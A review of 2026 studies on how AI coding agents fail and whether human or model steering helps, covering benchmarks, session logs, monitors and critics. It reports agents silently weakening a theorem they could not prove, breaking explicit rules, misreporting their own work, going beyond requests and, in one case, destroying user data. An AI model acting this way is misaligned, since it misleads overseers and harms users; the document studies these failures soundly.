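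Some of the most serious problems arose when the agent had to write new theorem statements. Its first version of the main theorem was too weak to combine results about parts of a program, and Paraskevopoulou had to point this out. Later, when it could not prove that programs that run forever still do so after translation, it silently removed the part of the statement that made this difficult. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem.

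Agents also do not always need an original to translate. After the port was finished, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active time to make the programs compiled by CompCert4Lean run faster. Without further human input, it designed, implemented and proved three optimisations new to the compiler: path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling. On 29 small programs, the resulting code took 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, although part of this gain predates the 24 hours. The optimisations are well known, but the agent had no existing CompCert proofs of them to translate. It did have a fixed correctness theorem, which prevented it from weakening the guarantee, and a measurable goal, which kept it on task.

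The same model added no new verified optimisation to the Rocq version in the same time, and two other models added none to either version. Each model was run once on each version, so chance may explain some of these results.

For simpler proofs, an agent may need no supervision. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, report that agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models behind Axon, built an interpreter for 47 processor instructions in 30 minutes, with a core verified in Rocq. The agents wrote the formal specifications from the instruction descriptions in the official processor manual, and nobody reviewed these specifications during the run. In the published example, the specification of a jump instruction uses the same helper functions as the code, so a mistake in one of those functions could appear in both and the proof would still succeed. The interpreter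 passed all 265 of its tests, but a language model wrote those too.

CompCert4Lean therefore probably needed so little steering in large part because of the original, which helped mainly by fixing the statements in advance. Better models probably helped too. Axon's agent ran on models from the first half of the year, whereas the porting team got access to GPT-6 Astra four days before the guided sessions that completed the last proofs.

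## What large samples show about agents' failures

Each project described so far involved one team and usually one program, so they show how agents fail but not how often. Three larger studies from 2026 counted failures across many tasks or sessions. All three deal mainly with ordinary software.

### Whole projects on an online judge

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, without human feedback. The projects are undergraduate coursework from an online judge, a server that compiles students' programs and runs them on hidden tests. They include a big-integer library, a train ticket system and interpreters for BASIC, Scheme and Python. Some are still demanding, such as a program that has to store data using no more than 6 MiB of memory.

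The researchers tested six agent programs, including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. The main models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three open-weight models also ran in Claude Code. Each combination attempted every project once and could submit between 2 and 18 versions, depending on the project. The judge returned a verdict each time, so the agent could revise its code. The 1,768 submissions received these verdicts:

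| Verdict | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 484 | 27.4% | – |
| Wrong answer | 740 | 41.9% | 57.6% |
| Time limit exceeded | 246 | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Runtime error | 124 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Compile error | 80 | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Memory leak | 62 | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Memory limit exceeded | 24 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Other | 8 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The 27% acceptance rate is a share of submissions, not projects. An agent that succeeds on its fourth attempt adds three failures and one success to the table. Scores for each agent's best submission were much higher. Codex with GPT-5 came first with 78 out of 100. Tests determined 80% of the score and a code review determined the other 20%.

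Many wrong answers came from missing features or a misread task. Every agent left seat management out of the train ticket system, and in a bookstore program a search for "math" also found "mathematics". Many timeouts came from code that was correct but inefficient. In a program that kept a contest ranking up to date, the agents' code re-sorted all the teams after every update, although each update affected only a small part of the ranking.

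The memory faults arise because a C++ program that reserves memory with "new" must later release it with "delete". In the BASIC interpreter, the agents' code reserved memory for the two sides of an expression and then called a standard function that converts text to a number. If the text is not a valid number, this function throws an exception, and the program leaves the current routine before it reaches the "delete" commands. The memory then stays reserved. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in 25 submissions. The usual remedy is to tie the memory to an object that releases it automatically, however the routine ends, but the agents tended to manage memory by hand.

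Invalid pointers caused another group of faults. A pointer holds a memory address, and a program may crash if it uses an invalid one. In a project on matrix calculations, 21 submissions failed because they accessed matrices through invalid pointers, even though the code contained checks. In another project, the code for rearranging a search tree did not check whether a neighbouring node existed. These counts depend heavily on the choice of projects, since all 25 leaks come from one project and all 21 pointer errors from another.

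The models also date from 2025. Several generations have followed, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the percentages no longer reflect what agents can do.

### 20,574 sessions with real developers

Agents worked alone in ProjDevBench, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined sessions in which a developer took part throughout. The study used 20,574 logs from 1,639 public repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. Most of the logs do not record the model, but in the source that does, Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses. The study does not sort the repositories by field, but its published examples concern websites, cloud services, databases and slides, which suggests that most of the software was ordinary.

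GPT-5.4 read each log and listed the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of them, often because the log did not show that the developer was dissatisfied or that the agent was at fault. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong and why. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

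| What went wrong | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule or constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
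| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The command-line column is more relevant here because it includes Claude Code and Codex, which wrote most of the programs in the earlier projects. Broken rules account for almost half of its episodes. Axon's agent did something similar when it weakened theorems it was supposed to prove, as did CLAX-PT's agent when it introduced a tuned number despite a rule against doing so.

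The most common cause, at 36%, was failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. In another 15% of episodes, the instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, and in 11% the agent acted before looking at enough of the project. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause in 27%. Its cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time, so these shares are rough. They still suggest that more detailed instructions would prevent only some of these failures. Automatically checking whether the agent followed a rule may help more than adding instructions to the prompt.

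Only 1,504 episodes, or 9%, ended with a visible fix. In 91.5% of these, the agent made the correction after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The study included an episode only if a developer had corrected the agent or objected, so it left out mistakes that the agent found and repaired before anyone complained. The 3.0% figure is therefore not a measure of how many of their mistakes agents correct overall.

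Most episodes wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust in the agent but did not damage the project. About 8% caused damage that was easy to undo, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of these, the agent's changes to a cloud login system destroyed user data.

The rate of such episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share involving faulty code also fell, while the share involving broken rules and inaccurate reports rose. Because the total was falling, these two problems may not have become more frequent, but they declined less than coding errors. The tasks and tools changed over the same period, so better models are only one possible explanation.

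### Chains of twenty requests

Developers in those sessions noticed mistakes and objected. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked what happens when nobody does and the agent continues to build on its own work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each:

1. Find the requests. The researchers looked for stretches of a project's history in which developers had changed both the code and its tests. They kept a stretch only if the new tests failed before the change and passed after it.
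2. Write the instructions. A language model described the required behaviour from the tests, without seeing the developers' solution.
3. Try to solve them. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each request eight times, starting from the developers' own code. GPT-5.6 then made eight attempts at those that Opus had never solved.
4. Revise the wording. Three models from different companies compared each description with the hidden tests, and two of the three also rewrote the rejected ones. The researchers kept only descriptions that all three models finally accepted.
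5. Run the original solution. A chain was released only if the developers' own changes passed every hidden test at every step.

The two models solved 78% of the final requests in step 3. Neither model solved another 20%, but the researchers kept these because the models had either found no gap in the description or rewritten it. These requests had little effect on the results, since agents passed them only 1 to 4 percentage points less often than the others. No human has yet reviewed a sample of the descriptions.

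In the main test, the agent received each request in a new conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. It could run its own tests but never saw the hidden ones or learned whether it had passed. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain of requests. On average, 51% of attempts ended with all the hidden tests passing, with averages ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

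Cuadron and Gupta contrast the agents' 51% success rate on chains of requests with 95% on requests given one at a time. Much of the difference arises because the chance of failure accumulates over a chain. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each request, its chance of passing twenty in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The agents did better than 36% because the 51% counts only the final state, so they could repair earlier mistakes. They completed fewer than 40% of chains without a failure along the way. Assuming a constant failure rate per request predicts this stricter success rate to within three percentage points for every model.

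Comparing outcomes at the next request gives better evidence that early errors harm later work. The table shows how often the agent failed that request's own tests, excluding tests that were already failing.

| Model | After a correct request | After an unnoticed error | The same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
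| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last column is needed because errors tend to occur in difficult parts of a project, where the next request may be difficult too. This difficulty explains about half of the increase for Fable 5, and the rest could be due to chance. For the other two models, the unnoticed error itself clearly made the next request harder. When agent-written code had passed the hidden tests, however, agents could build on it almost as well as on the developers' code.

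In one example, GPT-5.6 undid its own work. It had added three decorators, short labels that turn a Python function into a command, and two of them also had to work alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to make all three work together. The agent saw from the project's history that the decorators had only just been added and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them, and the two no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two earlier tests failed and were still failing at the end of the chain of requests.

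In 44% of the chains of requests that went wrong, the first failure broke something that had worked before, and in 85% of those cases the broken behaviour came from an earlier request in the same chain. Of all 4,787 failed requests, a language model classified 28% as damage to existing behaviour, 14% as missing parts of the request, 11% as wrong logic and 7% as new code that the program never reached.

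Flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures. A second model reran the doubtful cases and classified 795 of them, about one in six of all failures, as having a hidden test that was stricter than the description or contradicted it. Other attempts at almost all of the rerun requests had passed, so the tests were not impossible, but the agents' true error rate is probably somewhat lower than reported.

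### What "cannot be left alone" rests on

Cuadron and Gupta say in their paper's subtitle that coding agents "cannot be left alone", based on evidence that agents rarely notice their own errors. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that had passed those tests failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent that has misunderstood a request is likely to write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

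Asking another model to review the code did not solve the problem. The ten models judged pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted most of the incorrect solutions, and the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct ones. The incorrect solutions were a hard sample, because they had already been submitted as finished. Still, the result is a reason for caution about projects such as CoreForge, in which language models audited code that no person read.

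A simple message from outside did help. When a request had failed, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. More specific information was more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its failures after the bare message and 45% when the message named the failing tests.

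Neither message contains any strategy, and a program could send both. The evidence therefore shows that agents need an independent check, though a person doesn't have to do it. The agents that wrote specialised SAT solvers had such a check after every submission and worked well without human steering. In most software projects, though, someone has to write the tests first.

In a separate experiment, the researchers also left the tests for earlier requests in the repository, where the agents could see them. This raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, which had passed about 94% without them. Failures in these tests showed the agents when they had broken earlier work, but the tests also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

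### Memory faults, logic errors and expert software

Memory faults are a problem in code that agents write, but in ProjDevBench they were much less common than wrong answers. Runtime errors, leaks and excessive memory use accounted for 210 submissions, compared with 740 wrong answers, and not every runtime error involves memory. SATLUTION showed the opposite, with eleven segmentation faults and four failed validations among its 24 bad versions. Its agents were changing large C programs, which may have made memory faults more likely, but 24 versions are too few to establish a pattern. The other two studies cannot settle the question, because Python manages memory automatically and Tang and colleagues did not count memory faults separately.

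In all three studies, agents often submitted code with logic errors or missing features. The studies' percentages do not apply to solvers or simulation codes. Cuadron and Gupta class only 15 of their 140 projects as scientific or numerical, and half of the projects had fewer than about 420 lines of code at the start of their first chain.

The methods would also miss some of the most important faults in expert software. Tang and colleagues could count a mistake only if a developer noticed it. Aether.jl passed the standard tests despite its missing pressure term, so a developer who did not compare the code with the paper would have had no reason to object. Likewise, a MaxSAT solver that gives correct answers would pass hidden tests of those answers even if it ignored the algorithm it was supposed to implement. But some expert software has better checks, such as proof certificates for SAT solvers,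 than a typical website does. Failure rates in these fields could therefore be higher or lower than in the samples.

The samples also cannot show whether an expert's strategic advice would have prevented the failures. ProjDevBench excluded human feedback, and the messages in the chain experiment only reported that something was wrong. The developers in the 20,574 sessions gave plenty of advice, but nobody repeated their tasks without it.

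## Tests of whether supplied strategy helps, and of who chooses it better

The case for human steering rests on two claims: that agents do better when given a good strategy, and that people choose better strategies than models do. SATLUTION's team reported that their agents lacked good ideas and began supplying ideas themselves, so they relied on both claims. But if a model can give equally good advice, an agent needs a second model rather than an expert. Several controlled studies from 2026 tested one claim or the other, though almost all used ordinary software or machine-learning tasks.

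### Tasks built to need both a person and an agent

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared people, agents and human-agent pairs on Python tasks designed to be hard for a person or an agent alone. They tried to hinder agents with vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and unusual business rules, and to slow people down with repetitive work and algorithms that few courses teach. They kept a type of task only if a common commercial model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and several leading models solved at most 10% each.

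The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with up to an hour per task. Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4, also attempted 450 tasks on its own.

| Who did the task | Attempts | Fully solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 450 | 0.7% | 19% |
| Agent, with a researcher fixing only procedural failures | 450 | 2.9% | 30% |
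| Person alone | 90 | 18.9% | 34% |
| Person with the agent | 90 | 31.1% | 50% |

Task selection produced much of the gap between 0.7% and 31.1%, so the gap is weaker evidence for human direction than it appears. The study included only tasks that models from July 2025 or earlier had already failed, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later agents may solve some of them alone. People solved 28 tasks with the agent and 17 without it, a statistically significant difference, but this comparison measures the agent's benefit to people rather than the effect of human direction on the agent.

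People contributed something that repeated attempts could not replace. The human-agent pairs used about four times as many tokens per task as the agent alone, but the agent still solved only 3% of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. People may have contributed information about the task rather than strategy, for example by reading a diagram for the agent or deciding what a vague requirement meant. A clearer setup could also have provided that information.

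Agents also supplied some of the strategy, rather than only carrying out people's plans. In a questionnaire, 51% of participants, including 12 of the 15 best performers, reported adopting a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, such as another algorithm or library. Both figures are self-reported.

### A monitor that redirects a coding agent

Researchers can test advice more directly by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, had one model, GPT-5.2, monitor another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as it worked on 300 issues from open-source Python projects. At each check, the monitor reads the agent's recent steps and the action it is about to take. It then gives one of two kinds of guidance:

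- Advisory guidance is for runs that are going well or have only minor faults. The agent carries out its planned action and receives advice for the steps that follow.
- Replacement guidance is for an agent that is stuck, repeating a failed approach or about to make things worse. The monitor cancels the planned action and tells the agent to propose another.

The first check comes after five steps. Each piece of advisory guidance lengthens the interval between checks by two steps, to a maximum of 20, and replacement guidance resets it to five.

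In one task, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, clear a record's identifier after deleting the record. Django has two deletion routines, and records without dependencies go through the faster one. The agent changed the slower routine and was about to submit. The monitor cancelled the submission and pointed to the faster one, and the agent then solved the task.

The researchers tested two agent programs. With the monitor, one solved 127 issues, up from 51, and the other solved 119, up from 72. Two experts then read all 246 successful runs and judged that in 112 of them the agent would probably have failed without the monitor's intervention. The unmonitored agent had failed in 90 of these cases but succeeded in the other 22, so the experts' judgement was not always reliable. This is a reason for caution about supervisors' own accounts of which interventions mattered, since most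 of the earlier projects had no unmonitored run to check them against.

Replacement guidance was decisive in 88 of the 112 cases and advisory guidance in 24. Using both kinds also worked better than using either alone. In the first agent program, the monitored agent solved 42% of issues with both, 38% with only replacement guidance and 35% with only advisory guidance.

The benefit was much smaller for a stronger agent. GPT-5-mini solved 48% of the issues alone and 53% with the monitor, a gain of 14 tasks. Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit partly to GPT-5-mini's shorter runs, which gave the monitor fewer chances to intervene. The monitor may also have had less to add, because GPT-5.2 was probably a much better programmer than Gemini 2.5 Flash but not so far ahead of GPT-5-mini. The study has no result for GPT-5.2 alone, so it is unclear whether using it to advise a weaker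 model was better than having it do the tasks itself.

### Separating strategy from code

A monitor that programs better than the agent may help by telling it what to write, as well as by supplying strategy. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained small models, called critics, to point out errors and suggest a direction without giving code or commands. A critic read the agent's work every five or ten steps. The training examples came from Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

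The best of the trained critics for each of six agents raised the share of issues solved on a 500-issue benchmark by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. One critic had only 4 billion parameters but raised the score of a 120-billion-parameter agent from 20.4% to 34.8%, so a useful adviser can be far smaller than the agent it advises. Before training, however, the same critic gave bad advice that lowered the agent's score from 20.4% to 16.8%.

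Some of the gain came from session management. After 100 of the 150 allowed steps, the critic's message also included the number of steps remaining and a recommendation to submit soon. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted an answer in only 36% of its runs without a critic and 83% with one, and it also had the largest gain in solved issues. But o3-mini already submitted almost every time, and the share of issues it solved still rose from 19.0% to 29.4%, so the reminder cannot explain the whole effect.

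The clearest comparison uses Opus 4.6 itself as the critic. The agent, Qwen3-32B, solved 8.8% of the issues alone, 26.8% with high-level advice from Opus, and 40.6% when Opus could also give details. In a sample of 50 tasks with detailed advice, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from the critic in 23 cases, compared with only one case with high-level advice. More than half of the improvement therefore came without code from the critic, which is good evidence that strategy alone can help.

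In the published examples, the advice required little specialised knowledge. One agent kept using an editing command that silently inserted another copy of the same method, and the critic told it to rewrite the file another way. This advice resembles Rinard's questions to Axon's agent about why a proof was not working. Giving such advice takes a different skill from recognising that a group of slow formulas shares a hidden structure.

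### A good strategy that agents could not carry out

Advice helps only if the agent can act on it. Wang, Ye and colleagues examined 284 of the monitored agents' failures. In 39% of them, the monitor had given sound guidance in time, but the agent had not fully carried it out. In about half, the monitor had misdiagnosed the problem or given poor instructions.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) studied this limit with languages that programmers rarely use. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. The problems were simple, such as sorting whole numbers, but a Brainfuck solution can be thousands of characters long, and one misplaced command can break the rest of the program.

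The strongest agents found a way around this without a hint. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which let them refer to memory cells by name and reuse parts that worked. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. Of 80 problems, Opus solved 64 with generators and 27 when the researchers prohibited them. GPT-5.4 solved 79 with generators and 29 without.

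The researchers then gave three weaker agents a written description of this strategy. In another condition, they also supplied a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. Befunge-98, the other language in this test, arranges its code on a two-dimensional grid.

| Problems solved (of 80) | No help | Written strategy | Strategy and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
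| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The written strategy made little difference. The helper code raised Sonnet to Opus's score on Brainfuck but barely helped Haiku, the weakest of the three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents mainly lacked the ability to build the tools the strategy required, rather than the idea itself. Similarly, LLM2SMT's supervisors found that their explanations of a Lean proof failed but a worked example succeeded.

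This is compatible with the results from monitors and critics, because the written strategy was the same for every problem and came before the work began, whereas a monitor can respond to a particular mistake. The two kinds of study also used different tasks. Together they suggest that advice helps most when an agent has chosen the wrong approach but could carry out the right one. A supervisor who supplies only ideas may not help much when the implementation itself is too hard for the agent.

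### Experts and models as designers of experiments

The guides in *Cadence* and *Steer, Don't Solve* were models, so both studies support the value of advice but don't show that it has to come from a person. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly compared people and models as guides on eight tasks from machine-learning research, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

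In each run, a "researcher", either a person or a model, proposed experiments and interpreted the results without ever seeing the code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. When the researcher was a person, this matched the division of labour SATLUTION's team had recommended.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Every run was limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

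The main measure is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on a particular specialised program. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the researchers averaged the model's six runs per task but used only the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

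This lead is recent. In a comparison on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a multiplier of only 0.14, so the experts were about seven times as efficient. SATLUTION used even older models, so its team may have been right that their agents' ideas were weak in 2025, even if the same judgement would be wrong for the best models a year later.

The tasks favoured models partly because each had a clear score that took little time to compute, so a researcher could quickly see whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so they might have lost efficiency too. Still, the result suggests that models may be weaker when there is no single score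 to optimise, as is often the case for users of a simulation code.

The experts were also better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In solver development, skipping this check could lead an agent to keep a change that helped on a few formulas only by chance.

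*TasteVal* does not test the choice of a problem, although that choice is closer to what people did for primo when they picked the next bottleneck. Anthropic studied this kind of judgement in a separate benchmark, TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark cannot show whether people or models choose better, because its correct answers are human preferences and a model that recognised better projects than the experts did would lose points.

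### New ideas, and a fast algorithm that is not a fast solver

Choosing well among known methods is different from inventing one. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found no component that was new to the literature in those, in the experts' solutions, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the models' best runs. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol changed the structure of a published component in at most one in 30 of their solutions, compared with 8% of the experts'. Most of the experts' solutions combined published methods, as did most of the models' better ones. People therefore had no visible advantage in inventing methods on these tasks, though 40 hours of computing may be too little to develop a new method.

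In October 2026, an internal Claude model produced a major new idea in the theory of satisfiability. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the method, which applies to formulas whose clauses have at most three literals, and a formal version of the result exists in Lean. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) that, according to the paper, the model found the core algorithm without human intervention. The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which hundreds of papers had relied.

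With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to try. The hypothesis was that the exponent in any algorithm's worst-case running time must grow in proportion to n. A running time of 2^o(n) has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, but it may beat exhaustive search only when n is very large. For example, the exponent could be 1,000 × √n. With 10,000 variables, that is 100,000, far worse than the exponent of 10,000 for trying every assignment. The method would be faster only above a million variables, where both would take impossibly long.

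The real thresholds can be far higher. OpenAI announced a separate refutation at almost the same time. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm differs from exhaustive search only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Szeider did not analyse Anthropic's algorithm, so its threshold may be different. Practical solvers such as Kissat have no comparable worst-case guarantee, but they are fast on many real formulas because they exploit the formulas' structure.

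The discovery therefore does not improve any solver, but it is evidence against the view that models in general lack ideas about SAT. The conditions were also favourable, because people had stated the question precisely decades earlier and Lean could check the answer. By contrast, primo's supervisors had to decide which of many possible improvements was worth trying, and they could not prove that they had chosen well.

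Human input can also matter when it contains no expertise. Anthropic reports that, in a project on the Riemann zeta function, a staff member who was not a mathematician set the goal and left the mathematical choices to an unreleased version of Claude. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 further agents. The project ended with a new lower bound. The human contribution was to ask for another attempt. A program could also do that, but somebody had to judge that the attempt was worth the cost.

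### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies ran the same specialised project with and without expert steering. *TasteVal* comes closest, since it compared human and model strategists who directed the same coding agent. But its tasks were short machine-learning experiments, and no run combined an expert's ideas with a model's. A strong model's plan with one good suggestion added by an expert might work better than a plan made by either alone, even if the model makes better plans on average.

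The studies of monitors and critics properly compared agents with and without advice, but they used repairs to Python projects for which correct solutions already existed. Such repairs usually take far less time than building a solver or a simulation code. It is also unclear how the results apply to current agents, because the agents in both studies were relatively weak and *Cadence* helped its strongest agent least.

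### Communication, supervision and trust

Even if models came to choose better strategies than people, there would be other reasons to keep people involved. The position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, argues that the main obstacle to useful agents is shifting from whether they can do a task to whether people can understand, trust and work with them. It proposes four qualities that researchers should measure alongside success rates:

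- Task alignment: the agent understands what the user wants and asks when the request is unclear.
- Steerability: the agent offers choices at sensible points and changes course as the user intended.
- Verification: the user can judge whether the result is right.
- Adaptability: the agent remembers preferences and lessons from earlier sessions.

Higher success rates do not guarantee these qualities. The paper reports that agents' successful patches are consistently longer than the human reference solutions, which makes them harder to review. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of the developers using AI tools did not trust the output. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the user has to check whether the tests reflect the original intention, which may be no less work than checking the code.

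Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that people will still be needed as models improve, because agents that do more work will also face more decisions, many of which depend on personal preferences or on information that only one person has. This is convincing for the choice of goals, since skill at solver design doesn't tell an agent which formulas a company needs to solve, or how much speed a physicist would give up to keep a simulation code readable.

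The case for human steering is weaker where people can decide in advance what the goal is and how to check the result. Green and colleagues' specialised SAT solvers needed no conversation and no one to read their code, because a checker could confirm each answer. The case is stronger for projects like Aether.jl, where Ho repeatedly decided what the code should look like and whether its physics was right. The position paper defines ways to measure its four qualities but reports no experiment comparing agents on them. It gives good reasons to study how people and agents work together, but no evidence that human strategy improves the finished software.
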